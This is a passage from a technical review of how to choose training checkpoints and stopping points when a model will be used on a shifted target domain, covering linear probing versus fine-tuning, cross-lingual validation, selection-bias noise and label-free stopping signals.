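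We can add numbers to their illustration, which has two input dimensions and one feature. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is also x₁ + x₂, so the feature is perfect. The head starts at 0. In every source example x₂ = 0, while target examples vary in both inputs.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and raises the head v from 0 to 1. The model then predicts x₁ + x₂, which is correct in both domains. Fine-tuning changes v and b, the feature's coefficient on x₁, at the same time.

 

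Under gradient flow, v² − b² stays constant, here at −1. Training ends when v × b = 1, with b = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The model's weight on x₁ is then correct, but its weight on x₂ is only 0.79, because the coefficient on x₂ never changed.

No earlier checkpoint is better on x₂, since v rises steadily from 0 to 0.79. For v to reach 1, b would have to reach 1.41, and the model would then overestimate the effect of x₁ by 41%. Kumar and colleagues' proof for the general case uses the same dilemma. Their theorem bounds the target error L_T at every time t:

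√L_T(t) ≥ √s × [ (c/√k) × min(h, h²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here k is the number of features, w the true weights, and s the smallest variance of the target inputs in any direction. The factor c measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions missing from the source data, h measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and ε measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal. The right-hand side does not contain t, so the bound is the same at every checkpoint. If ε is large, the bound is negative and therefore useless.

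Kumar and colleagues also proved that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the target error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with the target error at any point during fine-tuning. They assumed that the source data span only some of the input directions, and that the pretrained features lie partly inside and partly outside those directions.

They tested the prediction on ten target sets. They normally chose the checkpoint and settings by source validation, but in one comparison they chose them by target accuracy, which gave fine-tuning the benefit of an oracle checkpoint.

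| Method | Average source accuracy (%) | Average target accuracy (%) | Average target accuracy with choices made on the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | – |

Even the best fine-tuning checkpoints were nearly 6 points less accurate than linear probing on average. The gap was largest on DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. There, fine-tuning reached 59.4% and linear probing 79.9% when selection was based on target accuracy.

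The result did not hold for every target. Fine-tuning was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their source domains. For models trained on satellite images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe, fine-tuning was worse when source validation guided the choices but better, by 40.2% to 37.1%, when target accuracy guided them.

### When linear probing is better

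The theory requires good pretrained features and a large difference between the domains, and Kumar and colleagues tested both conditions. On CIFAR-10.1, where the difference is small, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. They tested feature quality on Living-17, a set of animal photographs in which the target has different subtypes of each animal, such as polar bears instead of black bears. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the target and linear probing 66%. With a stronger one, linear probing scored 82.2% and fine-tuning 77.8%.

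The two-input example shows why feature quality matters. Suppose the pretrained feature is 0.5x₁ + x₂, which gives x₁ too little weight, and the head starts at 1. Linear probing has to double the head to fit the source data, which raises the weight on x₂ from its correct value of 1 to 2. Fine-tuning partly corrects the feature itself, so the weight on x₂ rises only to 1.20. On a target that depends mostly on x₂, the pretrained model would therefore be more accurate than every later checkpoint.

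Measurements inside the networks agree only loosely with the theory. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model, features along directions missing from the source data do not move at all. The target features moved here evidently because real source and target images have a lot in common.

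### Linear probing first, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning distorts the features partly because the head starts out random and has to change a lot. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first, then fine-tuned the whole network. This method had the best average accuracy on both source and target, as the table shows. On Living-17, it moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

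Higher source accuracy alone does not explain the gain on the target. Kumar and colleagues compared two checkpoints that both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL, another set of photographs of similar objects. The checkpoint from the two-step method scored 90.2% and the one from ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.8%, so the two-step checkpoint also had higher effective robustness.

Kumar and colleagues proved their guarantee only for perfect features and could not prove a similar result for imperfect ones. With perfect features, linear probing already solves the task, so the fine-tuning that follows has no error to correct and changes nothing.

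*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where the pretrained features are incomplete. A small network starts with 20 correct features and has to learn one more from 4,000 examples. During linear probing, the head adjusts the weights of the existing features to make up for the missing one. Fine-tuning then has to reverse those adjustments while it learns the new feature, and it distorts the old ones in the process.

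In the simulation, the two-step method did well for the first few epochs, but then its test loss rose. By the end, it had distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the feature layer throughout the run avoided nearly all of the distortion, though it took more epochs to reach its best result. The simulation shows that the choice of checkpoint can still matter after linear probing, but it does not measure accuracy on a new domain because the test data came from the fine-tuning task.

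### Which feature the network learns first

The two-feature example assumes that the model learns one feature faster than the other. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies what determines which feature the model learns first when one is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target.

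In Chen and colleagues' model, each input contains an invariant feature, which is equally reliable in every domain, and a spurious feature, whose reliability varies. In one setting, the invariant feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in both parts of the training data, while the spurious feature agreed 90% of the time in one part and 80% in the other. They proved that a simple two-layer network learns both features at once, but learns the spurious one faster at every step when it is more reliable in training than the invariant one.

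They also trained networks on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious clue to the label. When colour was the more reliable clue in training, ordinary training reached 12% to 17% accuracy on the target, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. When the digit's shape was more reliable, target accuracy was 73% to 74%.

These results explain why a network can fail on a target for a whole run, but they do not by themselves explain why target accuracy would peak. If the spurious feature has the larger weight throughout training, it decides every case in which the two features disagree. Target accuracy can improve late only if the useful feature's weight catches up, and it can peak early only if the network learns the useful feature first.

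A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the useful one. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which retraining only the final layer, on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, gave good accuracy on new domains. A checkpoint with low target accuracy may therefore still have good features.

### Which explanation fits which curve

The card game in Jin and colleagues' experiments resembles the example with the reversed feature. Arithmetic and the answer format correspond to the fast, useful feature, and the card values correspond to the slow, reversed one. Jin and colleagues link the later fall in target accuracy to rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors, the main directions along which each matrix acts.

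In the biology experiments by Fesser and colleagues, source scores also fell in the end. Fitting noise, or details peculiar to the training data, explains these results better than a reversed feature does, because a reversed feature harms only the target. Fitting noise eventually raises error in both domains, although not necessarily at the same time.

Feature distortion fits much of the evidence from CLIP. Training only the final layer lowered target accuracy less than fine-tuning all the weights did. Fine-tuning raised target accuracy mainly where the target was close to the source or the network started out weak. These results match the conditions that Kumar and colleagues identified. Their theorem does not strictly apply, because it covers a head that starts out random or at zero, and CLIP starts with a working classifier. But the example with the undervalued feature shows that the same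 mechanism can make a good starting classifier worse.

Effective robustness faded in most of the BiT runs by Andreassen and colleagues, but feature distortion cannot be the cause, because those runs trained only the final layer and left the features unchanged. Target accuracy was still rising, so the fading does not need such an explanation.

Qwen did best on Jin and colleagues' general-knowledge tests at checkpoint 0, before it was fine-tuned on mathematics. These tests resemble a direction whose weight was nearly right before training, so fine-tuning could improve performance only slightly but could reduce it a lot.

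The dips that Ren and colleagues observed have the same shape as the curve for the irrelevant feature. Their models quickly learned to give long answers and may have learned the reasoning that makes the extra length useful only later. The grammar networks of Murty and colleagues also fit the pattern of a useful feature that is learned slowly. Both explanations came after the results, and neither team measured how quickly its models learned separate features, which would be needed to test them.

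## What source validation costs, and how much of the gap is noise

In the linear regression examples, one source curve was compatible with two very different target curves. To measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on source validation in a real run, researchers have to test many checkpoints on the target domain and compare the best one with the one source validation would select. The measured gap tends to be too large, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

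### Training in English and testing in other languages

In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a network pretrained on text in many languages. They used only English examples (the source domain) and tested it in other languages (the target domains). This approach is common when a language has few labelled examples, and researchers who use it usually choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out English examples.

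The team used two tasks. In MLDoc, the model sorts news articles by topic, and in XNLI it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained ten models per task with different random seeds and saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data.

On MLDoc, the ten chosen checkpoints had nearly the same English accuracy, from 96.8% to 97.7%. Their French accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 78.4%, a spread of 15.0 points. This spread reflects both differences between runs and the choice of checkpoint within each run.

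Keung and colleagues studied the choice of checkpoint directly by drawing random pairs of checkpoints whose target accuracy differed by at least 0.5 points and counting how often the one with the higher target accuracy also had the higher English accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they repeated the count with validation articles in the target language. The table shows the results in percent for six of the seven target languages.

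| Target language | Lowest accuracy in ten runs | Highest accuracy in ten runs | Agreement with English validation | Agreement with target-language validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.7 | 82.3 | 59 | 92 |
| French | 63.4 | 78.4 | 57 | 97 |
| Italian | 63.2 | 69.2 | 56 | 95 |
| Russian | 64.5 | 71.7 | 55 | 90 |
| Chinese | 62.6 | 70.2 | 50 | 95 |
| Japanese | 60.6 | 67.7 | 42 | 98 |

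The checkpoint that did better in English did worse in Japanese more often than not. On XNLI, agreement with English ranged from 35% for Turkish to 88% for French. Agreement was generally higher on XNLI than on MLDoc, and Keung and colleagues attribute this to the XNLI test sets being translations of the English one.

The last column shows that the changes in target accuracy were real. Accuracy on two separate sets of Japanese articles moved in the same direction 98% of the time, which would not happen if the changes came only from which articles were in the test set. Keung and colleagues suggest that training on English alone makes the model forget some of what it learned about other languages in pretraining.

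They also ran an oracle comparison, in which they still trained the model on English but selected the checkpoint using validation examples in the target language. On XNLI in Thai, the oracle reached 57.3%, compared with 55.3% for the best of the ten runs that used English validation examples. The difference was 0.3 points in Bulgarian and Urdu, 0.1 in Vietnamese and zero in French. Because the English-selected figure is the highest of ten runs, these differences don't measure the selection gap within a single run. An engineer with only one run could have scored as low as 51.0% in Thai, the worst result of the ten.

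Published results vary in the same way. Four papers that fine-tuned multilingual BERT on MLDoc reported English accuracies within a point of each other, but Japanese accuracies from 56.5% to 73.2%. For XLM-R, a newer model pretrained on far more text, published scores on a question-answering test differ by about 3 points in English and about 6 in Chinese, and the Chinese score falls as the English one improves. The papers may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the ten controlled runs.

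### Early-stopped and final checkpoints of image networks

In most cases, source validation lowers target accuracy less for image networks. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of early-stopped and last-epoch checkpoints under two optimizers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The table shows what happened when training continued past the early-stopping point.

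| Dataset | What changes in the target | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS and Office-Home | Style of image, such as art or photographs | Source and target accuracy both fall | Little effect |
| VLCS | Collection that the photographs come from | Source and target accuracy both fall | Target accuracy more likely to rise than with SGD, but results vary widely |
| Colored MNIST | Colour clue points to the wrong label | No difference | Source accuracy falls, target accuracy rises |

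With SGD on the three photograph and art datasets, early stopping on source validation therefore protected target accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues' plots of individual runs are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their average size.

Early stopping lowered target accuracy on Colored MNIST. In the training data, colour predicts a digit's label better than shape does, because some labels are deliberately wrong and shape matches the label only 85% of the time. SGD learned to use colour. Adam went on to memorise individual training examples, including the mislabelled ones, which lowered its source accuracy but happened to weaken its reliance on colour. Naganuma and colleagues regard this as an accident of an artificial dataset. With a different network, ResNet-20, Adam lost its advantage over SGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of each previous step.

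Comparing two checkpoints per run reveals little about the others. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated the rank correlation between source and target accuracy within each run. The correlation is 1 if source and target accuracy rank the checkpoints identically, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, the average correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on which location was the target. Source accuracy was fairly steady during training, while target accuracy varied widely. Averaging the weights over the run raised the correlation to between 0.52 and 0.90.

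A low correlation costs little where target accuracy is nearly flat, but on TerraIncognita the swings were large, so the order mattered.

Source validation also chooses among finished runs much better on some datasets than on others. Naganuma and colleagues trained many networks with different settings, then compared the ten with the best source accuracy to the ten with the best target accuracy. With momentum SGD on PACS, the two groups averaged 85.6% and 86.9% on the target. On TerraIncognita, they averaged 44.7% and 56.1%.

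Source validation did better when Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained image networks for *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. When source accuracy was high enough, source validation could choose a network close to the best one on the target. Like the CIFAR-10.1 experiment by Recht and colleagues, this study compares different networks, not checkpoints from one run.

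### How DomainBed treats checkpoints

DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, appears to offer the comparison needed because it reports results for both source validation and an oracle. For each training method and target domain, it draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and trains a network with each. A selection rule then decides which network to report.

In DomainBed's selection code (Facebook's *model_selection.py*), source validation can choose any saved checkpoint from any of the 20 runs, while the oracle can choose only the last checkpoint of each run.

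The oracle can therefore do worse than source validation. DomainBed's oracle can use only the final checkpoint of a run, so it misses any earlier peak in target accuracy. Suppose a run reaches 74% on the target halfway through and ends at 66%. If source validation happens to choose the halfway checkpoint, it beats the oracle by 8 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their oracle results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

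A researcher could measure the gap from the benchmark's records, which store the accuracy on every domain at each saved step. The oracle chooses a network by its accuracy on 20% of the target images and reports its accuracy on the other 80%. This avoids the common error of letting a lucky score on the images used for selection inflate the result.

### Which validation score to monitor

Engineers who use source validation still have to decide whether to monitor loss, accuracy or something else. Two studies from 2026 tested this choice, but neither involved a change of domain.

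Apicella and colleagues compared validation accuracy with three validation losses. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. PolyLoss is a variant of cross-entropy, and C-Loss limits how much any one example can add to the total. The table compares the results for accuracy and the losses in networks trained with cross-entropy. As before, the figures are shortfalls in test accuracy at the 95th percentile, in percent, either after a full run or with a patience of 20 epochs.

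| Validation score | Images, full run | Images, patience | Tabular data, full run | Tabular data, patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.3 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| PolyLoss | 15.5 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 17.1 |
| C-Loss | 1.6 | 1.6 | 19.3 | 16.3 |
| Accuracy | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 19.8 |

On images, choosing checkpoints by cross-entropy lost about ten times as much target accuracy as choosing them by accuracy. As in the card game, a few confident mistakes can raise the loss while the number of correct answers is still growing, so the loss reaches its minimum too early. The figures for each loss are the same with and without patience, which suggests the loss had already reached its minimum when the patience rule stopped the run.

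No score was best throughout. Accuracy worked well on tabular data when it was used only to choose a checkpoint, but it was the worst of the four scores when it was also used to decide when to stop. The largest difference came from image networks trained with C-Loss and judged by macro-F1, a score that counts rare and common classes equally. The shortfall was 3.7% when macro-F1 was used only to choose a checkpoint from the full run, and 97.2% when it was also used to stop the run. In the worst cases, the network had learned almost nothing when training ended.

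For language models, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added another comparison: simply keeping the last checkpoint. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights on mathematics or commonsense questions. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints, and three rules chose between them:

- **Validation loss.** Keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out answers.
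- **Generated accuracy.** Let each checkpoint write its own answers and keep the one with the most correct.
- **Checkpoint agreement.** Find the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that gives it most often. This rule needs questions but no correct answers.

The next table gives average differences in test accuracy, in percentage points. The mathematics results cover 60 runs, and the commonsense results cover 12 new runs that the team planned in advance as a check.

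| Rule | Mathematics, vs validation loss | Mathematics, vs last checkpoint | Commonsense, vs validation loss | Commonsense, vs last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.71 | +0.01 | +1.05 | +0.09 |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.85 | +0.15 | +1.08 | +0.12 |
| Validation loss | – | −0.70 | – | −0.96 |

Both new rules beat validation loss by about a point, but mainly because validation loss chose checkpoints that were worse than the last one. The 95% confidence intervals for the new rules' gains over the last checkpoint all include zero. Chang and colleagues stress that such a result is inconclusive and does not prove the gain is zero. The intervals do make a large average gain unlikely, since none of the four extends above 0.37 points.

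Choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy worked slightly better with more validation data, improving by 0.32 points when the number of mathematics examples rose from 32 to about 310. In a further test with 1,024 different mathematics questions and 12 of the existing runs, the advantages over choosing by validation loss were smaller, at 0.45 and 0.14 points, and no longer statistically clear.

The learning rate fell steadily in all the main runs, which may have made the late checkpoints similar and the last one hard to beat. A target domain could still produce a large gap in these runs. But a selection rule can beat validation loss and still improve too little on the last checkpoint to justify saving and testing many checkpoints, so an engineer who plans to do this should compare the chosen checkpoint with the last one too.

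### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose that every checkpoint in a run has the same true accuracy p on the target domain. Each measured accuracy still differs somewhat from p, because the test set is a sample of n items. The standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the errors of the k checkpoints are independent, the highest score will on average exceed the true accuracy by about

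bias = m × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50.

If 16 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of each measured accuracy on 1,000 test items is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 points. The checkpoint that scores best will then seem about 1.77 × 1.45 = 2.6 points better than it is, and the measured selection gap will also average about 2.6 points. This false gap would be 8.1 points with 100 items and 0.8 with 10,000.

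Real checkpoints take the same test, so their errors are not independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score and leaves the differences between checkpoints unchanged. What matters is how often two checkpoints differ in whether they answer correctly. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the items, and d is similar for every pair, the bias becomes

bias = m × √(d/(2n)).

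If checkpoints with 70% accuracy make independent errors, d = 0.42 and the bias is again 2.6 points. If two checkpoints differ on only 10% of the items (d = 0.10), the bias for 16 checkpoints falls to 1.2 points. An engineer can calculate d from the answers already collected.

Running more seeds does not remove the bias if the researcher measures the gap in each run and then averages the gaps, because no gap can be negative. Averaging the target curves over the seeds before finding the peak works better because it reduces the noise in the curve.

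Noise can also make the peak appear at the wrong time. If all the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to score highest, so about half of such runs will seem to peak in the first half of training.

This bias also affects the shortfalls that Apicella and colleagues report. For tabular data, the best test score is the highest over as many as 20,000 epochs, and the smallest test sets have only about 100 examples. So part of the 10.4% shortfall from choosing by accuracy is probably noise, though less than if most of the checkpoints were not so similar. The bias is the same for every validation score in a given run, so it matters less when comparing those scores.

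### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The bias comes from using the same items to choose a checkpoint and to score it. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the labelled target data at random into two halves:

1. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
2. Measure its accuracy on the second half, and subtract the accuracy there of the checkpoint that source validation chose.
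3. Swap the halves and repeat, then average the results over many random splits.

A checkpoint that scored highest by luck on the first half has no advantage on the second. The result can be negative, unlike the ordinary selection gap, so the effects of luck can cancel out over many runs.

Chang and colleagues did this for 75 runs with 200 random splits each, comparing the chosen checkpoint with the last one. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for choosing, but only 0.05 points better on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain was noise, even though the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run were 3.5 points apart.

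The difference between the two halves is about 1.3 points, which is smaller than the formula for independent errors predicts. Each half of the main mathematics test had about 660 questions, so with 11 checkpoints and an accuracy of, say, 70%, independent errors would give a bias of 2.8 points. One would expect a smaller difference if the checkpoints share many of their mistakes.

Choosing the best checkpoint on only half of the items is also less reliable than using all of them, so the split method tends to underestimate what a perfect oracle could gain. The ordinary maximum tends to overestimate this gain, and in these runs it was 0.97 points above the last checkpoint on the full test set. On average, the truly best checkpoint was therefore probably between 0.05 and 0.97 points better than the last.

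### Which reported peaks are too large or too regular to be noise

The same calculation gives a rough test for peaks in small experiments. The table uses the formula for independent errors, with 16 checkpoints and the midpoint of the two accuracies. Assuming independence makes the noise estimate too high, because real checkpoints are tested on the same items.

| Experiment | Test items | Reported fall from the peak (points) | Average fall expected from noise alone (points) |
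|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, Qwen, to the end of the run | 234 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Card game, LLaMA, to the end of the run | 234 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Card game, comparison run, to checkpoint 1,200 | 234 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| RNA task with unseen immune cells, epoch 1 to epoch 4 | 102 | 21.6 | 8.7 |

Qwen's fall is smaller than the average fall that noise alone would produce, so its early peak may not be real. The other three falls are more than twice the noise estimate. In the comparison run, target accuracy also fell at every checkpoint listed, whereas noise would have moved it up as well as down.

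Sampling noise could spread the scores of ten equally good runs over about 2 points on the tests that Keung and colleagues used. Every spread on MLDoc is wider than that. The narrowest is 4.6 points, in Spanish, and the French spread is 15.0 points. On XNLI, noise alone could explain some of the spreads, such as the 1.6 points in Turkish.

Wortsman and colleagues compared only two fixed checkpoints of the large CLIP network, so its 12.2-point fall on ImageNet-A does not come from picking a lucky maximum. Late gains of 20 or 30 points, such as those that Ren and colleagues found on science questions and Csordás and colleagues found on COGS, are too large to be noise. But in Ren and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the three targets differed by only about a point or less between the sixth and eighth epochs, which could easily be noise.

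The peaks that Fesser and colleagues found in biology are harder to judge individually, because source validation lost at most 3.3 points in the main experiments. The stronger evidence is that the target score peaked between epochs 2 and 8, and was lower at epoch 32, in all six combinations of task and model. If the six training lengths had been equally good, each combination would have had about a 50% chance of peaking at epoch 1, 16 or 32, so six peaks between epochs 2 and 8 would be unlikely. Noise may still have shifted a peak from one tested length to the next, and it probably makes the peaks look higher than they are.

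## Stopping signals that use only the training run

An engineer with no target labels can still measure quantities such as the weights, the gradients and the model's answers to source examples during training. Researchers have proposed many of these as stopping signals. A small change to the two-feature regression example shows a limit that applies to all of them.

### One run and two possible targets

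In the run where the source rule is y = x₁ + x₂, the model learns x₁ quickly and x₂ slowly. The engineer might use the model on a target with the same rule, or on one where the effect of x₂ is reversed, so that y = x₁ − x₂. Both features have a variance of 1 in both targets.

| Time t | Source error | Target error, x₂ keeps its meaning | Target error, x₂ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
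| 1.2 | 0.169 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.37 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 3.48 |

On a target where x₂ keeps its meaning, the error keeps falling as long as training continues, while on a target where that meaning is reversed, it is lowest at about t = 1.2. Both targets share one training run, so the weights, gradients and source scores are the same for both. Any rule computed from them gives a single stopping time, which must be wrong for at least one target. The best compromise, t = 4, leaves the error about 0.44 above its minimum on each. Randomizing the rule does not help, because the odds would also be the same for both targets.

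The argument assumes that the rule contains no information about the target, that both targets are possible, and that their best stopping times are far enough apart to matter. It also applies outside linear regression. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long mathematical solutions, late checkpoints were the best at science questions but much worse than the starting model at refusing harmful requests, so no measurement on the mathematics data could have picked the right checkpoint for both.

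Real shifts are not arbitrary. Engineers rarely face a target where half of the useful features have reversed, and the CIFAR-10.1 experiment shows that source accuracy can rank models well on a natural target. This supports a narrower claim, that a signal may work for a class of shifts, such as blurred photographs or new combinations of familiar words. To rely on the signal, an engineer has to know whether the target belongs to that class. The engineer cannot learn this from the source data, but can sometimes learn it from a description of the task. For example, an engineer who is told that kings will count as 13 instead of 10 has reason to distrust a long run on the old rule.

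A signal also needs a fair test, because many quantities will correlate with target accuracy if researchers look for the correlation after the run. A stricter test is to fix a rule, use it to choose checkpoints and only then score the choices. Chang and colleagues did this for their commonsense runs, fixing the procedure before training and the chosen checkpoints before evaluating any of them on the test questions. Their test had no change of domain, but few of the signals below have passed a test as strict.

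### Rules that look for overfitting without a validation set

Some rules aim to detect ordinary overfitting while leaving every labelled example free for training. Mahsereci and colleagues start from the fact that a training set is only a sample. The gradient computed from it, which determines how each weight changes, differs by chance from the gradient that unlimited source data would give. Once the gradient is no larger than this chance difference, further training mostly fits the sample. Their rule stops the run when

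1 − (M/D) × Σ (g_k² / s_k²) > 0,

where M is the number of training examples, D is the number of weights, g_k is the average gradient for weight k, and s_k² is the variance of that gradient across examples. Since s_k²/M is the squared standard error of g_k, the rule compares each squared gradient with its squared standard error and stops when the average ratio falls below 1. If three weights have ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7, the average is 0.8 and the run stops, although one weight still has a clear direction to move in.

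Mahsereci and colleagues derived the formula and then used it to stop runs on small problems. On a set of breast cancer records, the validation loss fell throughout the run and so provided no stopping point, but the gradient rule did. The derivation assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A feature that is useful in the source domain but reversed in the target domain produces strong, consistent gradients, so the rule would not stop training until the model had learned it.

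Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed Label Wave, a stopping rule for training sets with wrong labels. After each epoch, the rule counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and keeps the checkpoint where the average reaches its first low point, using a patience window to ignore small fluctuations. In their experiments, the count fell while the network learned from correctly labelled examples and rose when it began to fit the mislabelled ones. Fitting the wrong labels disturbed the other predictions so much that the network could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labelled examples consistently from epoch to epoch.

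This turning point comes when wrong labels begin to do damage. If the source labels are correct and the problem is that the target follows a different labelling rule, there is no reason to expect a turning point. The stopping rule was also unreliable on noisy data when another team tested it. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025), it did no better than a validation set, and it missed the overfitting in one setting with noisy labels. Gradient disparity, an older signal based on the distance between gradients from different batches, did worse, with one version stopping too early and the other hardly ever stopping.

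### Alignment between gradients and weights

Hölzl and colleagues proposed a signal of their own and, unlike the designers of the earlier rules, tested its choices on shifted images. For each training example, they compute the cosine of the angle between the network's final-layer weights and the direction in which that example would push them. A cosine of 1 means that the example reinforces what the layer already does, and a negative value means that it pushes the other way, as mislabelled examples often do. Gradient-weight alignment combines these scores:

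alignment = average cosine / (excess kurtosis + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, so the alignment drops when a few unusual examples dominate. The rule skips the first 10% of training and keeps the checkpoint with the highest alignment after that. The calculation added about 2.5 seconds per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 16 seconds for evaluating a validation set of 1% of the data.

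The next table shows results for an image network trained from scratch. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain test images artificially corrupted with blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artefacts. Each entry is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from a network chosen using a validation set of 10% of the data.

| Test set | Validation set of 1% | Gradient-weight alignment |
|---|---|---|
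| CIFAR-10 (source) | −1.11 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-C | −0.92 | +0.55 |
| ImageNet (source) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| ImageNetV2 | +0.51 | +0.52 |
| ImageNet-C | +0.51 | +0.68 |

The alignment rule beat the baseline on every test set, but the network it chose was trained on all the data, while the baseline held out a tenth for validation. On ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, shrinking the validation set to 1% produced most or all of the same gain, so more training data may explain much of the improvement on those targets. CIFAR-C provides better evidence for the rule, although a 1% validation set there has only about 500 images, which makes checkpoint selection noisy.

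The alignment rule may also offer little improvement over finishing the run. With a different network on ImageNet, Label Wave never triggered, so its scores of 71.23% on ImageNet and 58.36% on ImageNetV2 are those of the last checkpoint. The alignment rule scored 71.25% and 58.62%, and its results varied by more than a percentage point across three runs.

For pretrained networks, Hölzl and colleagues had to change the rule. Alignment started high, dipped and then rose, so the original rule could have chosen a checkpoint from before the dip. The new rule finds the low point first, then picks the checkpoint with the highest alignment after it. It reached 74.32% on ImageNetV2, against 73.94% for the 10% validation set, but they designed it after seeing the curves. Corrupted images are also an easy kind of shift, in which the image changes but the correct label doesn't. Neither version has been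 tested on a target where the source and target peaks are known to be far apart.

### Sharpness and Fisher information

Sharpness is the increase in training loss when the weights change slightly. For small random changes δ to the weights w, the average sharpness is

S = average of L(w − δ) − L(w).

Worst-case sharpness measures how much the loss rises under the most harmful weight change of a given size. Many researchers have argued that networks with low sharpness do better on new data, because a small mismatch between training and test data should affect them less.

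The trace of the Fisher information is a related measure. A program draws a label ŷ from the network's own predicted probabilities for an input x, and computes how strongly the weights affect the log-probability of that label:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(ŷ | x)‖².

A high value means that small changes in the weights would alter the predictions a lot. Neither formula needs target data.

*Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu and Gurevych, 2024) uses these measures to time a decision near the start of training rather than the end. Liu and Gurevych studied gradual unfreezing, which trains only the top layers at first and adds a block of lower layers every k steps. Too small a k limits the gain in target accuracy, and too large a k lowers accuracy on both source and target. Sharpness and Fisher trace change rapidly at first, so Liu and Gurevych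 set k to the step at which these measures settle.

They formed this hypothesis on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then wrote a program that applied it to several datasets. The table shows accuracy on the target with standard training, the gain when the Fisher trace set the interval, and the largest gain from any interval they tried.

| Target | Standard training (%) | Gain with the Fisher trace (points) | Largest gain (points) |
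|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted MNIST | 33.36 | 20.76 | 30.63 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.36 | 1.20 | 3.25 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 45.10 | 0.72 | 1.78 |
| DomainNet, new image styles | 35.34 | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| XNLI, new languages | 71.84 | 0.65 | 2.26 |

Finding the largest gain requires target labels, and luck probably inflates it a little. Much of the gain in the other column comes from gradual unfreezing itself, so comparing the chosen intervals with random ones tests the signal better. The Fisher trace beat 83% of random choices on the corrupted images, 90% on DomainNet and 80% on the language tasks. The two versions of sharpness beat only 60% on the corrupted images, where a useless signal would beat about half. These percentages are based on very few decisions, because the program chose one interval per dataset and the researchers compared it with ten random ones.

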